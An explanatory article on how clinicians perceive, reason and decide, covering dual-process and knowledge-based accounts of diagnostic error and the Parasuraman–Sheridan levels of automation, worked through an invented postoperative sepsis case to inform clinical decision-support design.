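# How clinicians perceive, understand, decide and act: models of clinical cognition and their use in designing decision support

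## The stages of clinical work and what decision support does

Models of clinical cognition describe how clinicians get from a patient's signs to a treatment. Most came from psychology and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, and reached medicine through fields such as aviation. Designers of clinical software use these models to decide which part of the work a machine should take on and how much of that part it should do on its own.

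One such model divides clinical work into four stages. Perception is noticing the relevant signs in a patient, an image, a monitor or a record. Comprehension is combining those signs into an account of the patient's state, including its likely course. Decision is choosing a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. Operation is carrying out the choice, such as by placing an order, giving a drug or moving an instrument.

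### A patient on the ward

Ruth Hale, an invented patient, is 71, weighs 70 kg, and had part of her bowel removed three days ago. Her record lists a severe allergy to penicillin. At ten in the evening her vital signs are close to normal. At two in the morning a nurse finds her breathing 22 times a minute, with a pulse of 112, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 104, a temperature of 38.3 °C and an oxygen saturation of 94% without extra oxygen. She is awake and lucid, but she feels cold and her belly hurts more than it did.

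Noticing all this is the perception stage. It is harder than it sounds because the nurse has other patients, no single figure is alarming, and the change since ten o'clock matters as much as the values. British hospitals therefore use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which gives each vital sign points according to how far it is from normal and adds them up. Mrs Hale scored 1 at ten o'clock. She now scores 7, with two points each for breathing and pulse and one each for blood pressure, temperature and oxygen.

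The doctor on call then has to work out what is causing the signs. It could be sepsis, which Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, define as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. Sepsis fits because bowel surgery can leave a leak where the surgeon joined the two ends, and a leak causes fever and pain. But internal bleeding would also raise the pulse and lower the blood pressure, and a clot in the lung would speed the breathing and lower the oxygen. *Managing suspected sepsis*, from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), calls for an urgent assessment that considers alternative diagnoses, along with blood cultures and a set of blood tests. One of these measures lactate, which tends to rise when the tissues get too little blood. Mrs Hale's is 3.1 mmol/litre, and NICE gives anything over 2 as an example of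 evidence of poor blood supply. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) warn against ruling sepsis in or out on a single test. The doctor may recognise the pattern at once or reason it through step by step (psychologists call these System 1 and System 2). Either way, the doctor ends up with an explanation of what is wrong and a prediction of Mrs Hale's condition in an hour if nobody treats her.

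Several decisions hang on that account.

- **When to give antibiotics.** For a patient with suspected infection and a NEWS2 score of 7 or more, NICE wants broad-spectrum intravenous antibiotics within an hour of calculating the score. SCCM ties the clock to how sure the doctor is. If sepsis is probable or definite, the target is an hour from recognition. If it is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the doctor can investigate quickly and treat within three hours if the concern persists.
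- **Which antibiotic.** SCCM suggests covering anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen, when the source is in the abdomen. Piperacillin–tazobactam would do that, but it is a penicillin.
- **How much fluid.** NICE starts with 250 ml, reassesses after each dose, and sends the doctor to a senior colleague if 1,000 ml has not done enough. SCCM suggests at least 30 ml per kilogram in the first three hours for patients whose tissues sepsis has left short of blood, which for Mrs Hale comes to 2.1 litres. A program that recommends fluid has to follow one rule or the other, or leave the choice open.
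- **Whether to wake the surgeon.** If there is a leak, antibiotics will not close it. SCCM suggests dealing with a source of this kind early, ideally within six hours of the diagnosis.

Staff then have to carry out the decision. The doctor enters the orders, and the nurse fetches the antibiotic and ideally draws the blood cultures before giving the first dose. The drip also has to work. NICE recommends giving the first 250 ml of fluid over 10 to 15 minutes, a rate of 1,000 to 1,500 ml an hour, and tells staff to check that the pump can deliver it fast enough. A pump still set to 100 ml an hour would take two and a half hours to deliver the same volume, even if every earlier step had gone well.

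After the first dose of fluid, the nurse measures the blood pressure again and the sequence starts over. The order of the stages is also a simplification, because what clinicians already suspect guides what they look for. A doctor who suspects a leak presses on the belly, and one who suspects a clot looks at the calves. *Situational Awareness in the Context of Clinical Practice* (Feller, Feller and colleagues, 2023) describes this as top-down information processing, which runs alongside bottom-up processing from data to understanding.

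### What counts as decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or advice about a particular patient. Official definitions are broader. *Clinical Decision Support*, from ONC, the US government's health information technology office, includes reminders to patients, documentation templates and reference material as well as diagnostic help. The US Medicare agency's definition, which appears in the eCQI Resource Center's *CDS*, includes both general and person-specific information. The same page also describes decision support as "not simply an alert", although the pop-up warning is the form many clinicians know best.

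Each stage has a kind of tool that might have helped on Mrs Hale's ward. Staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, described three of these kinds of tool at a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

At the perception stage, software can check hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration and alert a clinician, which helps when nobody is at the bedside. At the comprehension stage, software can analyse a patient's record, detect probable sepsis and sound an alarm. This alarm gives the clinician a probable diagnosis, whereas the perception-stage alert only points out readings that need attention. At the decision stage, software can recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier courses of antibiotics. At the operation stage, the usual example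 is the order set, a prepared group of orders for one condition. A doctor who opens the sepsis set can sign for the cultures, lactate test, antibiotic and fluid together, and is less likely to leave one out.

A tool belongs to the stage of clinical work it helps with, and some tools belong to more than one. Diagnosis involves both comprehension and decision. A sepsis alert suggests what is wrong with the patient, and the doctor acts on that interpretation by deciding to treat her for sepsis. An order set makes ordering faster, but it also influences which drugs the doctor chooses because it lists some and omits others.

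Regulators classify the same tools differently. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The tests cover the data that go in, how specific the output is, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. On this interpretation, the sepsis alarm and the alert built on hourly readings are both devices, while order sets drawn from clinical evidence can fall outside the definition. The antibiotic recommender is an intermediate case, because FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program passes the other tests. But a recommender intended for emergencies like Mrs Hale's would probably count as a device, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

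### Two older models and a trap in their vocabulary

The four stages combine two older accounts. The first is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in the late 1980s in work on pilots. It means perceiving the elements of an environment within a span of time and space, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. These are Endsley's three levels, each built on the one below. On the ward, level 1 is knowing that a patient's pulse is 112 and temperature is 38.3°C. Level 2 is understanding that these readings, three days after bowel surgery, may mean infection. Level 3 is expecting the patient's blood pressure to fall.

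Situation awareness is a state of knowledge that informs the choice of what to do but includes neither the choice nor the action. Feller and colleagues add that the term refers to what somebody knows at a given moment, and that attention, memory and other mental faculties produce that knowledge. Saying that "the doctor lost situation awareness" therefore does not explain what went wrong. The doctor may have been exhausted, interrupted or fixed on the first explanation that came to mind, and each calls for a different remedy. Feller and colleagues also concede that nobody has defined adequate situation awareness well for clinical practice, which makes it hard to measure.

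The second account treats people as processing information in four steps: sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Unlike situation awareness, it includes the action itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used it as the basis for deciding which functions to automate. They matched each step with a function that a machine could perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it.

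| Stage | Endsley's situation awareness | Four-step account |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Level 1: perception | Sensing |
| Comprehension | Level 2: comprehension; level 3: projection | Interpreting, or "perceiving" |
| Decision | Outside the model, but dependent on it | Deciding |
| Operation | Outside the model | Acting |

The second row is easy to misread because "perception" has two meanings. In Endsley's model it is the first level and means noticing. In some versions of the four-step account, the first step is "sensing" and the second is "perceiving", which means working out what the information signifies, such as whether a chest X-ray shows inflammation. Two engineers who agreed to build "support for perception" could therefore build different products, one a clearer display of vital signs and the other a program that interprets X-rays. In the four-stage vocabulary, perception always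 means noticing, and comprehension means working out what the noticed information signifies.

Endsley treats projection as a separate level, but the four-stage scheme includes it in comprehension, because a patient's likely course is part of the account of that patient's state. An alert that Mrs Hale's pulse has risen by 18 beats a minute since ten o'clock supports perception. A forecast that she will need intensive care by morning supports comprehension, even if both appear as the same kind of message on the same doctor's screen.

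### Why the stage matters to a designer

An error at one stage can affect the stages that follow. Suppose the nurse, short of time, had guessed Mrs Hale's breathing rate and written down 16 instead of counting 22. A rate of 16 is normal and scores no points, so her total would fall from 7 to 5. Under the NICE rules, she would move from high to moderate risk and be due a review within the hour instead of an urgent assessment. The doctor could then reach her late despite reasoning correctly from the score.

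Most software used at later stages would not correct this. An alarm that calculates from the record would use the recorded 16. The antibiotic recommender and the order set would go unused, since nobody has yet thought of giving an antibiotic. A sensor that counts breaths, or a prompt to count them again, would have helped.

The blood test might still correct Mrs Hale's risk level. NICE tells doctors to treat a moderate-risk patient as high-risk if the lactate is over 2, and hers is 3.1. A later step can therefore catch an earlier mistake, but only if it uses new evidence, because reusing the same wrong number repeats the error.

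If the nurse recorded everything correctly but the doctor attributed the findings to bleeding, another alert about the pulse, pressure or score would add nothing, because the doctor already knows them. The doctor has not considered infection, so a useful tool would present it alongside bleeding and show which findings fit each. If the doctor instead recognises sepsis but chooses piperacillin–tazobactam, help with the diagnosis comes too late, and a tool needs to check the drug against Mrs Hale's allergies. That check usually runs when the doctor enters the order, so it seems to support operation, but it catches a mistake of decision, which shows that the timing of a message does not reliably show which stage it supports.

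A tool aimed at the wrong stage can also do harm. Feller and colleagues list interruptions and overload among the things that distract clinicians from the task and weaken their hold on information, and an unneeded alert is an interruption. Even a tool aimed at the right stage changes the work around it. As Parasuraman and colleagues write, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A sensor that counts Mrs Hale's breaths would have prevented the false 16, but it would also have given the nurse one less reason to be at her bedside at two in the morning, when Mrs Hale mentioned that her belly hurt more than before.

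## How clinicians reason: fast recognition, slow analysis and the role of knowledge

The doctor called to Mrs Hale's bed has to explain a set of abnormal readings. Psychologists have studied this comprehension stage of clinical work since the 1970s. Most now agree that it mixes quick recognition with slower analysis. They disagree about why it goes wrong, which matters for decision support because a program meant to correct hasty thinking would look very different from one meant to fill gaps in a doctor's knowledge.

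### Early guesses and stored patterns

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka set out the hypothetico-deductive account of diagnosis in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). Doctors form a few hypotheses early and use these to decide what to ask, examine and test. They rarely collect all the facts before interpreting them. As results come in, they keep, drop or re-rank each hypothesis. Mrs Hale's doctor, with a leak, a bleed and a clot in mind, might order a blood count to help test for the bleed.

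These early guesses are often good. Gruppen and colleagues found in 1988 that primary care doctors had the right diagnosis from the patient's opening complaint alone in 78% of cases. In another study, emergency physicians talked researchers through head-camera video of their own consultations. They had formed 25% of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and the other 75% in the first five minutes. The list of hypotheses stays short partly because working memory is limited. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, puts its capacity at four or five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed.

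The method can miss the correct diagnosis because a doctor tests only what is on the list. A doctor who never thinks of a leak has no reason to order the scan that would show it. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports diagnostic errors in 15% of the adult inpatients whose records the researchers reviewed. Failure to consider the correct diagnosis was a common fault.

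One source of hypotheses is the illness script, a clinician's stored pattern of who gets a disease, how it presents and how it develops. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also includes the disease's mechanism. A script for a bowel leak might start with recent bowel surgery. Bowel contents then escape into the abdomen, causing pain, fever and a fast pulse, and sepsis follows if nobody treats the source. Knowing this sequence helps the doctor predict the course of the illness as well as name it. According to the textbook *Clinical Reasoning*, a script may come to mind almost automatically or take conscious effort to find, and the diseases whose scripts fit the patient make up the differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations.

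Recognising a problem can also bring a treatment to mind. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the idea of the recognition-primed decision in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders, who said they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar type and thought of a workable response. They then imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw trouble. A senior surgeon who recognises a leak may similarly be thinking about operating before finishing the examination. Clinicians who reason this way understand the problem and choose a treatment at almost the same time, so software that waits for a confirmed diagnosis may give treatment advice after they have chosen.

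### Croskerry's two routes

In *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry (2009) tried to fit the various accounts into a single scheme. He started from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The scheme runs left to right from the patient's presentation to the diagnosis.

First, the patient's symptoms and signs reach the doctor, either directly or through someone else's account. Croskerry warns that second-hand accounts often lose detail and pick up the first observer's interpretation. The same warning applies to software that works from clinical notes.

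If the doctor recognises the main features, System 1 responds at once and without deliberate effort. Most doctors recognise a shingles rash or a typical heart attack this way, and the response is stronger when the picture is more distinctive. Other automatic reactions, including liking or disliking the patient, occur at the same time, and the doctor may be unaware of them.

If the doctor does not recognise the presentation, or finds it ambiguous, System 2 takes over. Croskerry's example is a headache felt all over the head, which could be muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or a bleed around the brain, among other things. The doctor has to distinguish between the possibilities systematically, which takes more time and attention than recognition does.

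Repetition is one of three further mechanisms that connect the routes. A student who cannot recognise a rash at first does so by reflex after seeing enough cases, so work that began in System 2 moves to System 1.

Another is override, in which either system overrules the other. A doctor may think "shingles" and then notice that the rash crosses the midline of the body, which shingles does not normally do. System 2 can then reject the first impression and force a reassessment. Croskerry holds that tiredness, distraction and inattention weaken this check, and cites a fivefold rise in diagnostic errors with fatigue and sleep loss. Intuition can also override analysis. A doctor may know a well-tested rule for estimating the chance of a clot in the lung, think it the best guide, and still follow a hunch about the patient. Croskerry grants that this is occasionally wise but thinks it irrational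 as a general strategy. Such overrides may also help explain why clinicians have been slow to adopt decision rules, presumably including those calculated by software.

The last mechanism, calibration, receives the outputs of both systems, which may or may not interact before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. Croskerry describes this step in much less detail than the others, and a designer would struggle to build anything from the description.

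Croskerry considers fast thinking (System 1) more prone to error than slow thinking (System 2). A table in the paper lists errors as "relatively common" in the first and "rare" in the second. System 1 fails when a disease looks unusual. In a large study of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), for example, the rate of diagnostic error was ten times as high in patients without chest pain. Croskerry attributes much of the error to heuristics, the mental shortcuts on which fast thinking relies, and to the biases that come with them. Clinicians can guard against these errors by stepping back and monitoring their own thinking. Croskerry compares this to the monitoring step "that occurs when clinical decision support tools are used", which would make decision support a kind of external System 2.

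Croskerry qualifies the paper's diagram in the text, saying that real reasoning may move back and forth along a continuum between the two systems and that researchers had done little work on the role of biases in actual clinical decisions.

### The case for missing knowledge

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, accept that doctors think both fast and slowly but argue that this does not explain their mistakes. In their view, errors arise in both modes because doctors lack access to the right knowledge. They also argue that the two modes are better understood as a consequence of the kind of knowledge a doctor retrieves than as independent processes.

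That last claim is the least intuitive. Suppose two doctors examine Mrs Hale. One has looked after thirty patients with leaks and thinks of them immediately. The other has only read about leaks, and has to recall the textbook list of signs and compare it with the patient. The second doctor is slower because they are drawing on formal knowledge rather than experience, not because of temperament or a decision to be careful. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, compare the thinking processes to engines and knowledge to the fuel, and attribute errors to problems with knowledge rather than with the processes.

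More thinking may not help a clinician who lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) gave residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) the case of a 32-year-old woman who woke up barely able to stand. She had lost 4 kg despite a normal appetite, felt constantly hot, and had trembling hands and a very low potassium level. The diagnosis is an overactive thyroid, which occasionally causes sudden weakness by driving potassium into the muscle cells. A resident who knows this can find the answer quickly, but one who doesn't could spend an hour on the case and get no further than "myopathy", a disease of the muscles, which the researchers marked as partially correct.

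Croskerry could accept much of this, since in the 2009 model fast recognition comes from earlier learning. The dispute is over what would have prevented the error, and reviewing old mistakes does not settle it. If a doctor never considered a leak, one reviewer can attribute the error to premature closure (stopping the search too soon) and another to ignorance. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study that asked physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine to identify biases in written cases. The physicians agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. They found twice as many biases when the last sentence of a case gave a wrong diagnosis as when it gave the right one.

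Experiments can better distinguish between the two accounts because the accounts lead to different predictions. If biases in fast thinking cause most errors, doctors should make fewer errors when they slow down or learn about biases, and more when somebody interrupts them. If gaps in knowledge are the main cause, experience should matter far more than any of these.

### Experiments on speed and interruptions

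Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, asked 75 Canadian medical graduates to diagnose 25 written cases and timed their answers. Faster answers were more often right, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. The pattern appeared in 23 of the 25 cases and remained after the researchers allowed for the graduates' licensing examination scores. This gives some reason to doubt that quick diagnoses are the dangerous ones. It does not show that speed is safe, because people answer quickly when they know the answer, so easy cases are diagnosed both quickly and accurately.

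Members of the same group then tested the effect of speed. They told 96 residents to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. Both groups diagnosed 20 cases on a computer. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and the fast group 69, yet their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The groups came from successive years, 2010 and 2011, so the comparison was not randomised.

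Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions and interrupted some of the 20 cases with sights and sounds. The fast instructions cut the average time per case from 73 seconds to 55, and interruptions added about 8 seconds, but neither the instructions nor the interruptions changed accuracy. The more experienced emergency physicians got 71% of cases right, compared with 43% for the residents, and were also quicker.

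Alajaji and colleagues expected interruptions to harm diagnosis and tested this in three experiments. In the first, 42 residents diagnosed eight cases, and half of them had to stop during every other case to solve a word puzzle or an anagram. The interrupted group scored 0.88 out of 2 and the others 0.91. The researchers suspected that the puzzles were too artificial and that residents recovered easily because they could reread the whole case. In the second experiment, they therefore interrupted 78 residents with realistic requests, such as an intern asking for advice about another patient, and did not let them return to the first part of the case. The scores were 0.95 with interruptions and 0.94 without. The third experiment, with 30 residents, added time pressure, and the interrupted group scored 0.42 and the others 0.37. The experiments found no evidence that interruptions did harm, though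 samples this small could miss a modest effect.

Severe time pressure may increase errors. Researchers at three Saudi hospitals gave senior residents eight cases and told 23 of them after every case that they were behind schedule. These residents averaged 96 seconds a case, compared with 152 seconds for the 19 residents who were not hurried, and made 37% more errors. The messages could have caused anxiety as well as haste, so the result does not isolate the effect of having less time to think, but it does suggest that the claim that speed makes no difference is too strong.

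All these experiments are also limited by their use of written cases, in which the writer has already picked out the important findings. They therefore test comprehension but barely test perception. An interruption might not stop a doctor from explaining a breathing rate of 22, but it could still stop a nurse from measuring it, so the results do not contradict Feller and colleagues' worry about interruptions on the ward.

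### Biases that experimenters can produce

Cognitive bias is still real. Researchers can induce it, most reliably as availability bias, which means overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether recently seen cases can mislead doctors. Residents first evaluated a set of cases, then diagnosed new ones by first impression, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents made errors consistent with having been misled by the earlier cases.

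Reading can have the same effect. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014) reports an experiment in which 38 internal medicine residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two looked superficially like the disease they had read about, and two looked like the other one. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 on the first pair and 0.70 on the second. This is a substantial loss, but the researchers chose the cases to mislead, so the experiment cannot show how often such errors happen with real patients. A similar earlier case can also help, as in two dermatology studies where doctors were more accurate when they had already seen an example of the same disease.

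Mamede and colleagues then tested structured reflection as a remedy. The doctor returns to the case, lists the findings, and looks for any that do not fit the working diagnosis. The doctor then names other possible diagnoses, checks the findings against each, and changes the answer if one of them fits better. Reflection improved accuracy among both first-year and second-year residents.

This result is consistent with both positions. Reflection is slow and deliberate, as Croskerry would want, but it also makes doctors search their memory for specific facts about specific diseases, which an instruction to "be careful" does not. Its benefits seem to depend on what they know. In a further experiment by Mamede's group, deliberate analysis helped residents with complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. Medical students improved on the simple cases but not on the complex ones, presumably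 because they did not yet know enough to solve those.

Reflection is also hard to use in practice because somebody has to decide when to do it. In a Reuters Health report, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong object that it takes extra time and "must be applied selectively to be practical". Doctors are not good at selecting which diagnoses to reconsider. When researchers in Hamilton, Ontario, let 47 residents go back over 16 cases and revise any answer, the residents changed only 8% of their diagnoses, although more than half of the originals were partly or completely wrong. Their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2.

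When doctors choose to change a diagnosis, they more often correct an error than introduce one. *Blink or think* uses keystroke records from 500 residents who took the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification examination in 2010. They changed 12% of their answers to the diagnosis questions, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as the reverse. Reconsidering therefore has some value, particularly on complex cases, but doctors do not reconsider often enough to catch most of their errors.

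### Training and checklists against bias

Teaching doctors to recognise biases, which is meant to prevent the errors attributed to them, has had disappointing results. Emergency medicine in particular has adopted cognitive forcing strategies, which are mental routines for checking one's own reasoning when a bias is likely. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned senior medical students on an emergency rotation to receive case-based teaching in these strategies or not. The two groups made diagnostic errors at the same rate.

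Prompts at the moment of diagnosis have done little better. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a mnemonic, SLOW, meant to make people slow down and think again. Their randomised online trial gave medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America cases written to provoke bias. The mnemonic made no difference to accuracy, as a later paper, *Diagnostic Reboot*, notes.

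The most useful experiment for a designer compared the two remedies directly. *Content-Specific Checklists*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), summarises this 2013 study by Shimizu and colleagues. They gave medical students either a list of diagnoses to consider or a general debiasing checklist, which asked, for example, whether they had allowed for the flaws of mental shortcuts. The list of diagnoses improved accuracy over intuitive diagnosis, particularly in difficult cases, but the debiasing checklist had no significant effect. These were students working in an experiment, and a list may help experienced doctors less because they know most of what is on it.

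Some evidence points the other way. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a non-randomised experiment with five cases, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a comparison group. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies and counts 60 interventions as at least partially successful. But that review covers health-related judgments in general, and the interventions most often targeted excessive optimism. Persuading people to be realistic about a health risk is a different task from helping a doctor choose between diagnoses.

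Even a favourable average would need to be interpreted carefully. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, point out that earlier estimates pooled workplace tools with teaching tools, which left the effect of the workplace tools unclear. Nursing has hardly any evidence on either kind of tool. According to *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026), only five of 77 studies of bias in nursing tested an intervention.

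The idea that bias is the main cause of error is still popular. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency medicine residents, Ginsburg (2025) says that medical errors are "largely due to errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge" and describes the research on bias training as mixed but tending to show a benefit.

### What each account means for software

Suppose again that Mrs Hale's doctor has blamed internal bleeding and is about to order a transfusion. A designer who attributes diagnostic errors to bias would build something to interrupt the doctor's reasoning. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) matches the interruption to the bias. For anchoring (sticking to a first impression), software could impose a short delay before the final decision or require several hypotheses at the start. For confirmation bias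 (looking for supporting evidence), it could ask the doctor to look for findings that count against the favoured diagnosis. Some AI tools similarly ask clinicians to commit to a view before they see the tool's output.

A designer who thinks missing knowledge caused the error would list both infection and bleeding on the screen, with the findings that fit each, and note that a scan could help to distinguish a leak from a bleed. Doctors who already knew this would lose a few seconds, but those who didn't would gain a new hypothesis and a way to test it, which the question "What else could it be?" cannot provide.

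The experiments favour giving clinicians knowledge over giving them general advice about how to reason. Advice to slow down or watch for bias has mostly failed, while experience has made a large difference and a simple list of diagnoses has helped. This support is only moderate, because much of it comes from trainees reading written cases, and several of the researchers who ran the speed experiments, including Norman and Sherbino, are also the leading critics of the bias account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a less one-sided review of the literature, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to a comparable degree. It still predicts that AI will help most by giving clinicians relevant knowledge and helping them distinguish between hypotheses without adding to their mental load, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

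In practice the two designs overlap. Greengrass starts from human limits and biases but recommends, among other things, that AI act as an external store of disease patterns, which is a way of supplying knowledge. A prompt to consider alternatives is also more useful if it lists them, though it may list bad ones. Greengrass warns that language models given messy real-world data can produce misleading suggestions that clinicians then have to check.

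A program that gives information only when asked will miss many important errors, because doctors who do not suspect a mistake have little reason to look anything up. The residents in Hamilton did not change most of their wrong answers. The software therefore has to show information unprompted at least some of the time. It also needs a way to detect when a doctor is likely to be wrong, or it will interrupt the many quick diagnoses that are right.

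Facts on a screen are only one kind of knowledge. Pelaccia and colleagues think experts differ from novices mainly in their experience of cases, and they recommend practice. In one study they cite, students who learned to read heart tracings from a mixture of conditions were about 50% more accurate on a new test. Software might provide some experience of cases at the bedside by showing the doctor a similar past patient. The comparison might help if that patient had the same disease as Mrs Hale, but a superficial resemblance could mislead the doctor, as the Wikipedia article misled the residents.

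## Types and levels of automation

Knowing what a doctor is missing helps a designer decide what a program should offer, but not how much the program should do without the doctor. A hospital that wants to treat patients like Mrs Hale sooner could buy software that displays vital signs more clearly, estimates the chance of sepsis, recommends an antibiotic, or sends the order to the pharmacy by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues built their model for choices like these. It separates the type of automation (which function a machine performs) from the level (how much of that function it performs without a person).

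### Four functions, each with its own level

Information acquisition means collecting data and presenting them to someone. Automation that helps people see what is going on can work at different levels, and *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives an example from aviation. A low-level collision display shows the pilot all nearby aircraft, and a high-level one shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. On a ward, a low-level display would list every patient's readings, and a high-level one would show only the patient who seemed to be getting worse. The high-level display would save the nurse time, but the nurse would no longer choose which patients to look at.

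Information analysis means deriving new information from the data. Software might do a little of this by drawing a trend line through Mrs Hale's pulse readings, or more by combining her pulse, temperature, lactate and recent surgery into a single probability of sepsis. With the probability, the doctor gets an answer sooner but cannot tell from the number alone which findings produced it.

Decision and action selection means choosing between alternatives, which depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are as well as on analysis. A 30% chance of sepsis might justify immediate antibiotics for a patient who could die within hours, but not for one who is well enough to wait for a scan. Software that recommends treatment therefore contains somebody's judgement about which mistakes are worse, even if its makers never wrote it down.

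Action implementation means carrying out the choice. An ordinary infusion pump does this almost entirely by itself, but it automates none of the decision, because the nurse sets the rate.

In the opposite arrangement, a machine decides and a person does the work. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) analysed a large survey of German workers, not specific to healthcare, which covered computer systems and production machines that give people instructions. A substantial part of the automation was at the decision stage, while people still carried out the actions. Similarly, a nurse who gives whatever dose the screen shows carries out the action but does not control the decision.

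### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of levels is older than the four functions. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The version in the 2000 paper has these steps:

| Level | What the computer does |
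|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
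| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose software is helping to choose Mrs Hale's antibiotic. At level 3, it shows the doctor three treatments that cover bowel bacteria and avoid penicillins. At level 4, it recommends one of them. At level 5, it also sends the order once the doctor approves. At level 6, it notifies the doctor that the order will go to the pharmacy in ten minutes unless the doctor objects. An implanted defibrillator is higher on the scale, at roughly level 8 from the clinic's point of view, because it shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm and stores a record for the clinic to read later.

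Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a small change to the software, but it can make a large difference to patient care. The doctor can stop an antibiotic order at either level. But if the doctor is busy with someone else and does nothing, the patient gets no antibiotic at level 5 and gets the one the software chose at level 6. Which level is safer depends on how often the software is wrong and whether a late dose does more harm than a wrong one.

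The scale fits some clinical work poorly because it describes one computer and one person. An antibiotic order passes through a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, any of whom might stop it. A patient notices a shock from an implanted defibrillator at once, but the clinic may not learn of it until weeks later. The scale's ten levels also cover only choosing and acting. For the other functions, Parasuraman and colleagues offer a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, so two designers who agree on "high" automation of analysis may still have different products in mind.

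Other researchers have used fewer levels, and surgical robots have separate autonomy scales. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the first level, the person works alone. At the second, the system makes suggestions, and the person decides and acts. At the third, the system acts if the person agrees, and at the fourth, it acts unless the person vetoes. At the fifth, the system does everything. This scale is easier to remember, but it leaves out how much information the system gives people after it has acted. That matters on a ward, because a doctor who does not know about the first dose of a drug may order another.

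### Choosing a level and testing it

Parasuraman and colleagues turn the model into a design procedure. The designer picks a function to automate, proposes a level of automation, and predicts how it will affect users' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, which are the primary criteria. If the predicted effects are bad, the designer changes the type or level and repeats the evaluation. If they are acceptable, the designer checks the design against secondary criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of errors, and may revise it again.

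A hypothetical sepsis program watches vital signs, estimates the chance of sepsis, and orders an antibiotic at level 6, giving the doctor ten minutes to veto the order. The doctor no longer has to look up the guideline and type the order, which reduces some of the workload. But the doctor now has to decide whether to veto each order before the time runs out, and a countdown may start while the doctor is resuscitating another patient.

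Doctors would probably have less situation awareness if the system started treatment when a countdown ran out than if they chose the drug themselves. Choosing the drug requires them to think about where the infection is and what the patient is allergic to. If they let the countdown run out, they may not even know that treatment has started. Wickens attributes part of this loss to the generation effect, in which people remember their own actions better than what a machine did for them.

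Complacency means failing to monitor a system because it is usually right. If a program's first forty orders are sensible, few doctors will check the forty-first carefully. Skills may also fade, as when someone who relies on a calculator forgets how to do long division. Trainees are at greater risk than their seniors because a trainee who rarely chooses an antibiotic may never learn to do it well.

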